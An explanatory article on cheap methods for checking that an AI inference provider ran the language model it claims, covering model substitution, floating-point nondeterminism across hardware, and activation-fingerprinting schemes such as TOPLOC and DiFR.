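# Cheap checks that an AI provider ran the language model it claims

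## What can a provider change unseen, and what would a check have to show?

Most people who use a large language model do not run it themselves. The bigger models fill the memory of several GPUs (specialised processors), so companies called providers run them and charge for access. A customer sends a text, the prompt, over the internet and gets a text back. Some models are open-weight, meaning that their parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), are public. Many providers sell nominally the same open-weight model and compete on price and speed.

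The customer sees little besides the answer. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers as of March 2025. Four returned no log probabilities, and the most any provider returned was for the twenty most likely candidates at each step. The text itself doesn't prove which model wrote it, so a provider can run a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. Substitution means running anything other than the claimed configuration. The verifier is whoever checks for it, whether the customer, a platform, another machine in a network, or an auditor.

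### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. For every token in the text so far, each layer of the model computes a long row of numbers, the activations. From the activations of the last layer the model computes one raw score, a logit, for each token that might come next. A setting called the temperature, *T*, governs how the logits ℓ become probabilities:

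pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

If the two leading candidates have logits 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top candidate (greedy decoding). Two common filters remove unlikely tokens before the software samples one. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

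*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gumbel-Max trick, which most current serving software uses to draw tokens. The software draws one random number gᵢ for each token in the vocabulary, from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. This reproduces exactly the probabilities above. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the sampling seed. This matters for verification because anyone who knows the seed can regenerate all the random numbers, and the token then depends only on the logits.

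After drawing each token, the model appends it to the input and runs again. This phase, called decoding, is slow because the model can't start on a token until the previous one exists. The prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the model processes them in a single pass, called prefill. Both phases take the same arithmetic per token. But during decoding, a GPU serving one customer has to fetch all the weights from memory for each new token, while during prefill it can use one fetch for thousands of tokens.

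Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of prefill over generation at three to five times in practice, but it can be far larger. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) ran Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on one GPU. The model processed a 4,096-token prompt in 0.72 seconds, or about 5,700 tokens a second, but generated only 21 tokens a second, a gap of about 270 times. With 32 requests at once, the gap shrank to about 20 times because the requests shared each fetch of the model's weights.

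The tokens of a finished answer are also all known, so a verifier with its own trusted copy of the model, the reference model, can feed in the prompt and answer together and recover the logits and activations at every position in one pass. This is called replay. On Solberg's figures, a 512-token answer to that 4,096-token prompt takes about 25 seconds to generate and under one second to replay. The verifier still needs the weights and a machine that can hold them, which excludes nearly all individual customers for the largest models.

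### What there is to change

The crudest substitution is to serve a smaller model from the same family. Cai and colleagues give the example of serving Llama-3.1-70B in place of Llama-3.1-405B, which has almost six times as many parameters to store and multiply.

Quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, saves in a less obvious way. While it decodes, a model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the so-called KV cache, and this cache competes with the weights for GPU memory. Solberg compared Qwen2.5-32B in its usual 16-bit format with an 8-bit version. For a single request the 8-bit version was only a fifth faster. With 32 requests it wrote 542 tokens a second against 270, because the 16-bit weights left too little room for 32 caches and the server could handle only about 19 conversations at a time. The loss in quality was slight: perplexity,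 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.7%. Twice the output from the same hardware for a loss of that size is a tempting trade, and a customer who merely reads the answers has little chance of noticing it. (A provider may also sell the 8-bit version openly, in which case 8-bit is the claimed configuration and there is no substitution.)

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists compression of the KV cache among the changes a provider might make, along with altered weights and an altered system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the customer's text. Using fewer bits per number in the cache leaves room for more customers. Altered weights may be no cheaper to run. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under heavy load might send requests to a differently fine-tuned variant (one with extra training on other data) simply because it has spare capacity.

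A hidden system prompt saves no computation, since the model has to read it, but it can change what the model tells the customer. Cai and colleagues used a prepended instruction to tell three models from other developers that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models' accounts of their own origin became much less reliable. Wrong sampling settings also save no computation and usually come from carelessness, but they give the customer text from a different distribution than the one advertised. A provider can also cut answers short, which does save money. It can make any of these changes to only a fraction of its traffic.

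### Cheating and breakage

Two cases from 2025 show how hard it is to infer a motive from bad output. In the first, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had published the weights of its model Kimi K2, and other companies were serving it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company built a public test because performance was inconsistent across vendors and customers had no easy way to check it. The test sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts in which the model may call a tool, such as a search function. According to EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit with its own version of the test, the main measure is an F1 score that compares the vendor's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service. The score is high only if the vendor makes most of the calls that the official service makes and few others. Karvonen and colleagues report that some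 vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity.

An honest operator can easily do worse than those numbers by mistake, so they don't prove fraud. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the public weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and got 218 valid tool calls where Moonshot's service got 1,286. The weights were fine, but the model was getting incorrect prompts. vLLM silently dropped a formatting option, so the prompt ended right after the user's message, without the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model often continued with plain text. Empty messages in the conversation history turned into scraps of code. A parser also discarded valid calls whose labels had a slightly unusual form.

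Repairs brought the count to about 1,000. More than 300 further calls failed validation, and among these the engineer found calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls with an additional component that restricts which tokens the model can choose. Part of the gap between a vendor and the official service therefore came from software that was not included with the weights, so a check against "Kimi K2" is unclear unless it defines what Kimi K2 includes.

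Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, later reached a similar view. It attributes a significant portion of the anomalous benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread, subtler differences between third-party services and Moonshot's own. Moonshot's newer test suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable for testing a new deployment but far too much computation for daily monitoring.

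The other case involved a developer serving its own models. Users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, dates the earliest fault to August 5 and thanks users for the detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the technical postmortem that followed:

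- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens for several models, for between four and nine days.
- A compiler bug damaged the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

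The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* links the faults to distinct symptoms: odd characters and broken code in some outputs, and poorer word choices in others. Karvonen and colleagues describe these as a single bug when they retell the episode. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its account is detailed and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but customers had to take it on trust because the weights are secret and no outsider has a reference model. Outside audits, such as those of resellers, therefore have to rely on weaker evidence.

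Complaints alone do not show where a fault lies. When users again reported worse answers in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in its coding tool and related products, while the underlying model service was unaffected.

### What a passing check would prove

A check detects a departure from the claimed configuration, whatever the reason for it. If a provider's prompt formatting is broken, a flag is correct even though nobody cheated. A false alarm is a flag against a provider that ran what it claimed, and a miss is the acceptance of one that didn't. Cai and colleagues call these a false positive and a false negative, but some papers swap the terms.

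False alarms and misses are both possible because correct runs on different machines produce slightly different numbers, so every cheap check has to accept some disagreement, called its tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs by experiment. The verifier collects scores from all the hardware and software setups it regards as acceptable, then flags a provider whose score falls outside that range. A wider range means fewer false alarms but more misses. A platform that checks 10,000 batches of answers a day at a false-alarm rate of 1% will wrongly flag honest providers about 100 times a day, so a single flag can justify checking again but is hardly enough to justify a fine.

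What a passed check shows depends on the evidence it uses. Cai and colleagues call a provider honest if, for every prompt, its possible answers have the same probabilities as the advertised model's. A verifier can test this statistically using only the text the provider returns. A pass shows that the answers look typical of the advertised model, but only for the prompts the verifier sent, and any other system with the same distribution of answers would also pass.

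Activations give much closer evidence about the weights. A provider can send a short summary of them, called a fingerprint, and the verifier can compare it with the activations from a replay. Agreement shows that the claimed model produces these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Text from any source gets a valid fingerprint once it is run through the right model, which Karvonen and colleagues call reconstructability. Fingerprints can miss accidental errors for the same reason. The compiler bug at Anthropic made the service pick the wrong tokens after the model had computed its scores, so fingerprints of the activations would still have matched.

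To show that the text was sampled from the model, the verifier must also check the random draw, which requires the seed. With the seed and the logits, it can work out which token the claimed configuration would have produced at each position. Karvonen and colleagues found that provider and verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens. Solberg adds that the provider must not choose the seed.

Each method also moves trust to someone else. A customer who cannot run the model must rely on an auditor who can. Re-runs by other parties help only if at least one of them is honest. Trusted execution environments, chips that sign a statement of the code they ran, need no re-run, but the customer must trust the chip's manufacturer.

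| Evidence | What a pass supports | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test on answers | The answers to the test prompts look typical of the claimed model | The source of the reference answers, and that the provider treats test prompts like any others |
| Fingerprint of activations, with replay | The claimed weights give these activations for this text | The holder of the reference model, and its choice of tolerance |
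| Replay of tokens under a known seed | The claimed model and sampler would have picked these tokens | The same, and that the provider did not choose the seed |
| Re-runs by other parties | Independent runs agree with the provider's | At least one honest party with the weights |
| Trusted hardware | A genuine chip ran the stated code | The chip's manufacturer |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights fixed in advance gave exactly this output | Cryptographic assumptions, and that the fixed weights are the claimed ones |

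### Why providers do not simply send a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince anyone that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. The main objection is that producing the proof takes the provider a long time. With zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a provider running Llama-2-13B on one GPU spent 986 seconds committing to the weights (publishing a short value that binds it to them), which it does once per model. Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens then took 803 seconds, and the verifier checked the 188-kilobyte proof in 3.95 seconds. Later papers misreport these figures. Ong and colleagues give 986 seconds as the time to prove and 803 as the time to validate, and Karvonen and colleagues multiply the one-time commitment time by 2,000 tokens to get 23 days.

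Proofs have become much faster since. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3 at about 174 and 86 tokens a minute, respectively. Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, handles a model of 400 billion parameters and hides the weights, with proofs of about 18.8 megabytes, but by default each proof covers a single token and leaves out the sampling. Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. It is not zero-knowledge, so it suits only open-weight models. Producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents per request. The provider also has to serve an integer-only version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic is not exactly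 repeatable. That version's perplexity is 8.3% higher than the original's, a much larger loss than the 0.7% from the 8-bit substitution.

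## Why do two honest runs of the same model disagree?

Unlike Solberg's integer-only proof system, the cheap checks work with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, where two correct runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers. Nearly all the differences arise because the hardware rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has three parts, much like scientific notation: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds the digits. In the bf16 format, which most models use for their activations, a sign bit s, a stored exponent e and a 7-bit mantissa m normally stand for the value

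(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

Between 1 and 2, the mantissa gives bf16 128 steps of about 0.0078 each. The step size doubles between 2 and 4, and doubles again at each higher power of two. The hardware rounds any result that falls between two steps, so a bf16 number has only two or three reliable decimal digits at any scale. Other formats divide their bits differently, and fp8 has two common layouts.

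| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0 in bf16. The two bf16 numbers nearest to the answer are 1.0 and 1.0078125, and their midpoint is 1.00390625. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1.0 gives about 1.0043, which is above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125. If we start with 1.0 and add the small numbers one at a time, each result is below the midpoint and rounds back down to 1.0.

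- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which lies above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1.0 again.

Both results are correct bf16 arithmetic. In fp32 the two orders happen to give the same sum, but higher precision doesn't always prevent disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test that added eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders. Even in a 64-bit format, this gave 102 different totals.

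GPU programs usually keep the running total of a matrix product in fp32 and convert only the finished result to bf16 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*). This makes disagreements rarer but not always smaller. If two fp32 totals differ in the seventh digit and lie on either side of a bf16 midpoint, the stored results differ by a full bf16 step.

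### What changes the order

Many operations in a language model involve long sums. *LLM-42* (2026) lists matrix products, attention (the step in which a token uses information from the tokens before it), normalization, and the exchange of results between GPUs. For each operation, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, which typically divides the work among many processors and may split one long sum among several of them.

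According to Thinking Machines Lab, two honest runs can disagree because a customer's request is rarely processed in the same batch twice. The same requests in the same batches would give the same results. The lab disputes a popular explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that the order of additions depends on which parallel computation finishes first. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, and they point out that a normal pass through a language model contains no operation that depends on that timing.

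A server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. *CoRun* (2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four values. In a small batch there is too little work for all the processors, so the kernel splits the row between two of them and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch each processor can take whole rows, and might compute ((a + b) + c) + d. A customer's numbers therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. But *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size hardly changes the activations for the prompt's own tokens.

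Attention complicates every check that uses replay. When a provider generates the 1,000th token, the KV cache already covers the 999 before it, whereas a replay starts with an empty cache. Thinking Machines Lab describes a kernel that sums over cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of, say, 32. For 80 cached and 48 new tokens, it needs three blocks for the cache and two for the new tokens. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks, so the partial sums differ.

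Replay can therefore change the order even if the verifier has the same GPU and software. Ong and colleagues compared the 128 largest activations of the last layer between generation and replay. With an A100 GPU on both sides, 16 of the 128 exponents disagreed in the worst case. Between an A100 and a consumer RTX 4090, the worst case was only 18. Across three attention kernels it was 28, and one kernel reached 28 even when they compared it with itself.

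Different GPU models also use different kernels. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. With Nvidia's standard library, none of their seven test matrix products was identical on all three GPUs, even in fp32. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the entries differed, though by no more than five millionths of the output's scale.

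Part of the reason is the tensor cores, which do most of the multiplication. Their internal rounding is undocumented and changes between GPU generations. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used specially constructed inputs to work out the rounding rules, and can exactly reproduce matrix products from three generations on an ordinary processor.

Large models need several GPUs, and providers commonly split the weight matrices of each layer between them (tensor parallelism). In some layers each GPU computes its own share of the outputs in full, and the split changes nothing. In others, each GPU holds a slice of the inputs X and of the weights W, and the GPUs then add up their partial results:

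XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

Here C is the number of GPUs, so changing it regroups the sum. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with everything else fixed. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems, varied by over 4%.

A software update can replace any of these kernels. Such noise is also sometimes hard to tell from other differences. For example, the standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs only because the date had changed. A verifier that rebuilds the prompt a day later could make the same mistake.

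### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large open-weight models have a further source of noise because they are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another. If 7 and 8 have almost equal scores, rounding determines which of them runs, and the token then passes through different weights. A router can therefore turn a small error into a large one, whereas in a dense model, which has no router, a small error going into a layer normally produces a small error coming out.

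*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often two programs running the same model choose different experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a serving program, and the same text was then fed through the same weights in Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When Megatron reused the routing that SGLang had recorded, the gap between the two programs' token probabilities fell by half, almost to the level of a dense model, which shows that routing accounts for most of the noise beyond a dense model's. Serving and training programs probably differ more than two servers do, so the percentages may be lower for a provider and a verifier.

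Other customers' requests can also affect the routing more directly. Karvonen and colleagues note that limits on an expert's capacity can make a token's route depend on what else is in the batch.

### From one rounding to a different answer

Most of these errors don't change the text, because the top token's logit is usually well above the next one. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in greedy answers from three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but at about 1% of positions it was below 0.1. Moving to a different GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 in bf16. The chosen token changes only where the shift is larger than the gap and favors the second token.

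In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two tokens' logits was therefore about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, rounding one of them the other way would be enough to explain the difference.

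How often this happens follows from the two measurements. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions with a gap below some small x is roughly ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. Only half of all shifts go against the leader, so for a typical shift Δ the chance of a flip at any one token is about

p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

and the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With ρ = 0.1 and |Δ| = 0.063, p is about 0.3%, which gives an answer of 500 tokens a 79% chance of containing a flip. The measured rates were of this order: between 31 and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, got a different greedy answer on at least one pair of GPUs. The formula also shows why better precision never quite solves the problem. A tenth of the noise means a tenth of the flips, but there is no level of precision at which they stop.

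If rounding changes a single token, the two runs diverge for good, because every later token depends on it. They are then continuing different texts, so the differences between them are no longer just rounding errors.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

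Different wording can also lead to different results. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its answers to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens.

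The standard deviation in accuracy is large partly because the benchmark has only 30 problems. Each problem counts for 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Even so, over 90% of its MATH500 answers diverged somewhere in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Average accuracy can be fairly stable while hardly any individual answer is reproducible, so a verifier can't just run the prompt again and compare texts.

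In replay, one differing token doesn't lead to more, because the verifier's model always continues from the provider's text, even where it would have picked a different token. This is why Karvonen and colleagues could find agreement on over 98% of tokens under a shared sampling seed, although copies of a model diverge when each continues from its own text.

In their detailed results, the match rate varied by model and setup. For two dense models with 8 billion parameters, about 99% of tokens matched across all the honest setups, which differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and serving software. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly 100% matched when both sides used the same setup. The rate fell to 97 or 98% when the provider used another GPU type or split the model across four GPUs. It fell to 95% when the provider used different software, so an honest provider of this model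 can disagree with the verifier on one token in twenty.

### Why large activations are steadier than small ones

A check that compares activations can avoid some of the noise by choosing which ones to compare. The last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, and the smallest are the least reliable.

Honest runs disagree because cancellation magnifies small rounding differences. Each layer adds its output to a row of numbers that passes through the whole model. Sometimes it adds a number almost equal and opposite to the one already there, so the leading digits cancel and what remains is largely rounding error. For example, subtracting 1.0 from the two results of the bf16 sum above, 1.0078125 and 1.0, leaves 0.0078125 on one machine and exactly 0 on the other, while the true value is 0.0043. The difference between the machines has grown from less than 1% to 100% of the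 larger value, and the stored exponents are also far apart, at 120 and 0.

Small errors rarely change large activations. Suppose an error of 0.01 has built up in two activations, one of 50 and one of 0.02. Near 50, bf16 values are 0.25 apart, so rounding will usually remove the error. The activation of 0.02 could end up anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03.

Ong and colleagues tested this with 2,000 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. For the 2,048th generated token of each answer, they compared the exponents from generation with those from replay, starting with only the largest activations and then adding more.

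| Activations compared, largest first | Exponents that differ | Exponents off by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 128 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 256 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 512 | 2.1% | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 2,048 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 8.5% | 16,071 |

The rise isn't perfectly smooth, but most of the disagreement clearly comes from the smaller half of the activations. About 15% of the exponents in that half differed, and it contained nearly all the extreme deviations, which Ong and colleagues attribute to cancellation. Among the 64 largest activations, 1,027 of 128,000 exponents differed, all but seven by a single step.

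When the exponents agree, the mantissas are usually close too. Mantissa errors grow over a long answer because later tokens are computed from cached results that already contain errors, but Ong and colleagues found that this growth was moderate.

### Why an exact hash fails

The standard way to check that two parties hold the same data is a cryptographic hash, which condenses any amount of data into a short string. Changing a single bit of the data changes the string completely. This is ideal for files, which must be identical, but when the hashes of two sets of activations differ, a checker can't tell from them whether the cause was one rounding difference or a different model. Ong and colleagues make this objection to VeriSplit, an earlier scheme that hashes activations.

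Even the steadiest activations don't match often enough for a check to require an exact match. If 0.8% of exponents differ, and differ independently, the exponents of the 64 largest activations will all agree about 60% of the time. For an answer with 16 such groups, all the exponents would agree about three times in 10,000. The mantissas would have to match as well, so an honest provider would fail almost every check.

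Rounding the numbers more coarsely before hashing them doesn't help much, because some will always lie close to a boundary between two rounded values. Even if noise gives each number only a 1% chance of crossing a boundary, at least one of 128 numbers will cross in 72% of cases. Computing in fp32 isn't enough either. When Cooper and colleagues did so, the gap between the top two logits was exactly the same on an A100 and an L40S at only 4% of positions.

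Exact comparison works only if the provider and verifier remove the noise by doing every sum in the same order. This usually slows the computation and requires both to use compatible kernels and often the same hardware. Otherwise, the verifier has to check whether the numbers agree within a tolerance.

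## How can a short fingerprint of a model's activations be checked?

Activations can differ slightly between runs even when the provider uses the claimed model, so a fingerprint must keep enough information about them for the verifier to measure how much two runs differ. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, a short summary that stays comparable when its input changes slightly. The provider computes these fingerprints while generating an answer, and the verifier compares them with the activations from its replay.

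Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *VeriLLM* that this again requires a trusted party, because somebody has to re-run the model and supply the correct values. The objection is weaker for an open-weight model, since anyone with the hardware can re-run it to produce the values or check someone else's, although most customers don't have that hardware.

### From activations to 258 bytes

For each token, the last hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B is a row of 4,096 numbers, so 32 tokens give 131,072 numbers, which take up 262,144 bytes in bf16. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, which rounding disturbs least. For each one, it needs the value and the index, a position from 0 to 131,071.

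A plain list of the 128 indices and values would take 17 bits per index and 16 bits per value, or 528 bytes in all. TOPLOC uses about half of that because it doesn't store the indices. The provider computes a polynomial that passes through 128 points, with each activation's index as the x-coordinate and its value as the y-coordinate, and sends only the coefficients. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own replay and evaluates the polynomial at their indices to recover the provider's values.

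In ordinary arithmetic the coefficients would be long fractions, so TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime small enough for every coefficient to fit into two bytes. The indices go up to 131,071, which is larger than the prime, so two of them could wrap around to the same x-coordinate. To prevent this, the provider looks for a number, called a modulus, that gives a different remainder for each of the 128 indices when they are divided by it. The provider then uses these remainders as the x-coordinates.

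As a toy example, suppose the three largest activations are at indices 5, 12 and 20. The modulus must give each index a different remainder, so it cannot divide any of the differences between them, which are 7, 8 and 15. This rules out 1, which divides all three, 2 and 4, which divide 8, and 3 and 5, which divide 15. The smallest modulus that works is 6, which gives remainders of 5, 0 and 2.

Let the three values be 8, 3 and 9, and let the arithmetic wrap around at 11. The polynomial through the points (5, 8), (0, 3) and (2, 9) is

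P(x) = 3 + 8x + 3x²

For example, P(5) = 3 + 40 + 75 = 118, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. The fingerprint consists of the modulus 6 and the coefficients 3, 8 and 3.

If the verifier's replay has its largest activations at the same three indices, the polynomial returns 8, 3 and 9, which the verifier can compare with its own values. But noise may have changed the ranking and put index 22 in third place instead of index 20. The remainder is then 4, and P(4) = 83, which wraps around to 6. That value is unrelated to the provider's activation at index 22, so the comparison will almost certainly count as a mismatch.

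Index 18 would cause a different problem. It leaves the same remainder as 12, so the verifier would get the wrong activation's value. Such mix-ups are common with a modulus of 6 but rare with a large one. The provider doesn't have to use the smallest modulus, and the software seems to use large ones. In the example that Ong and colleagues give with their program library, all five fingerprints begin with the same two bytes, which encode the number 65,497.

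The size of a fingerprint follows directly. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the modulus takes another two:

128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes

The library's example keeps four values instead of 128, so its fingerprints are 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 bytes long. With 128 values, the fingerprints take up about 8 bytes per token, a thousandth of what the complete activations would need. The provider makes one fingerprint for the prompt and one for every 32 generated tokens, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has 33 fingerprints, or 8.5 kilobytes.

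A provider can make these fingerprints with very little slowdown. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training project in which volunteers' machines ran a model and fingerprinted its output. The machines built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU generated the next tokens, which slowed generation by only about 1%.

### Comparing with a tolerance

For each of the 128 indices, the verifier now has the provider's value and its own. It splits both into exponent and mantissa and applies three limits, which for bf16 are:

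- at most 38 of the 128 exponents may differ;
- where the exponents agree, the mantissas may differ by at most 10 steps on average;
- the median difference between those mantissas may be at most 8 steps.

A few large errors can raise the mean, but the median rises only if the typical activation has shifted. Both limits are loose. A bf16 mantissa has 128 steps, so 10 steps amount to between 4 and 8% of a number's value. In the library's example, the verifier's activations are all 1% larger than the provider's. Every exponent still matches, and the mantissas differ by at most two steps on average, so a uniform error of 1% counts as noise.

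Ong and colleagues tested whether these limits separate honest from dishonest runs, using 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues, and three models of roughly the same size (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it). For the honest runs, they varied the type and number of GPUs and the attention kernel. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs in which the provider had secretly altered the prompt had at least 67. With the limit at 38, they report no false alarms and no misses, whether the provider had changed the model, the prompt or the precision.

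A test that makes no errors in 2,000 trials could still have an error rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. At a rate of 0.15%, a platform that checks 10,000 answers a day would average 15 false alarms a day. Fingerprints from the same answer aren't independent, so counting each one as a trial would make the bound much too tight. Rerunning the same prompts on other GPUs also adds less evidence than testing 2,000 new prompts.

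The bound on misses is also limited to the kinds of cheating that were tested. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) tried others. They confirmed that TOPLOC catches nearly all of the changes its inventors had tested, but it caught only 82.59% of a set of changes designed to be harder to notice. Among changes that would save a provider money, it caught 97% of cases of skipped layers, 73% of cases where simpler approximations replaced weight matrices, and 62% of cases where the provider used 4-bit weights. An approximated layer produces nearly the same output as the original, so the final activations hardly change.

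Baser and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, and a company that employs three of them paid for part of the work, so they had a reason to look for changes that TOPLOC misses. The pattern is still plausible. They also argue that Ong and colleagues tuned the fixed limits to their own test attacks. If so, the 0.15% bound is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the limits were set before the test.

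### Projecting activations instead of selecting them

TOPLOC's fingerprints of the last hidden state contain enough information to reveal 4-bit weights, despite the low score. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced TOPLOC's fixed limits with a cut-off learned separately for each model, the fingerprints detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from relatively few tokens. Most of this information is lost when one set of limits has to fit every model.

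Their own scheme, Activation-DiFR, drops the selection of large activations altogether. Provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, which has k rows and as many columns as there are activations, D. Each row is a random direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. The provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the k resulting numbers, f = Pa. The verifier does the same with its own activations â and computes the distance between the two results:

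d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖ = ‖P(a − â)‖

The second form shows that d depends only on x, the difference between the two sets of activations. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of x along D perpendicular directions add up to ‖x‖². A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so the squared component of x along it is ‖x‖²/D on average, and the squared components along k random directions add up to an average of k/D of the total. The verifier can therefore estimate the full distance from about eight numbers instead of 4,096 by multiplying the short distance by √(D/k).

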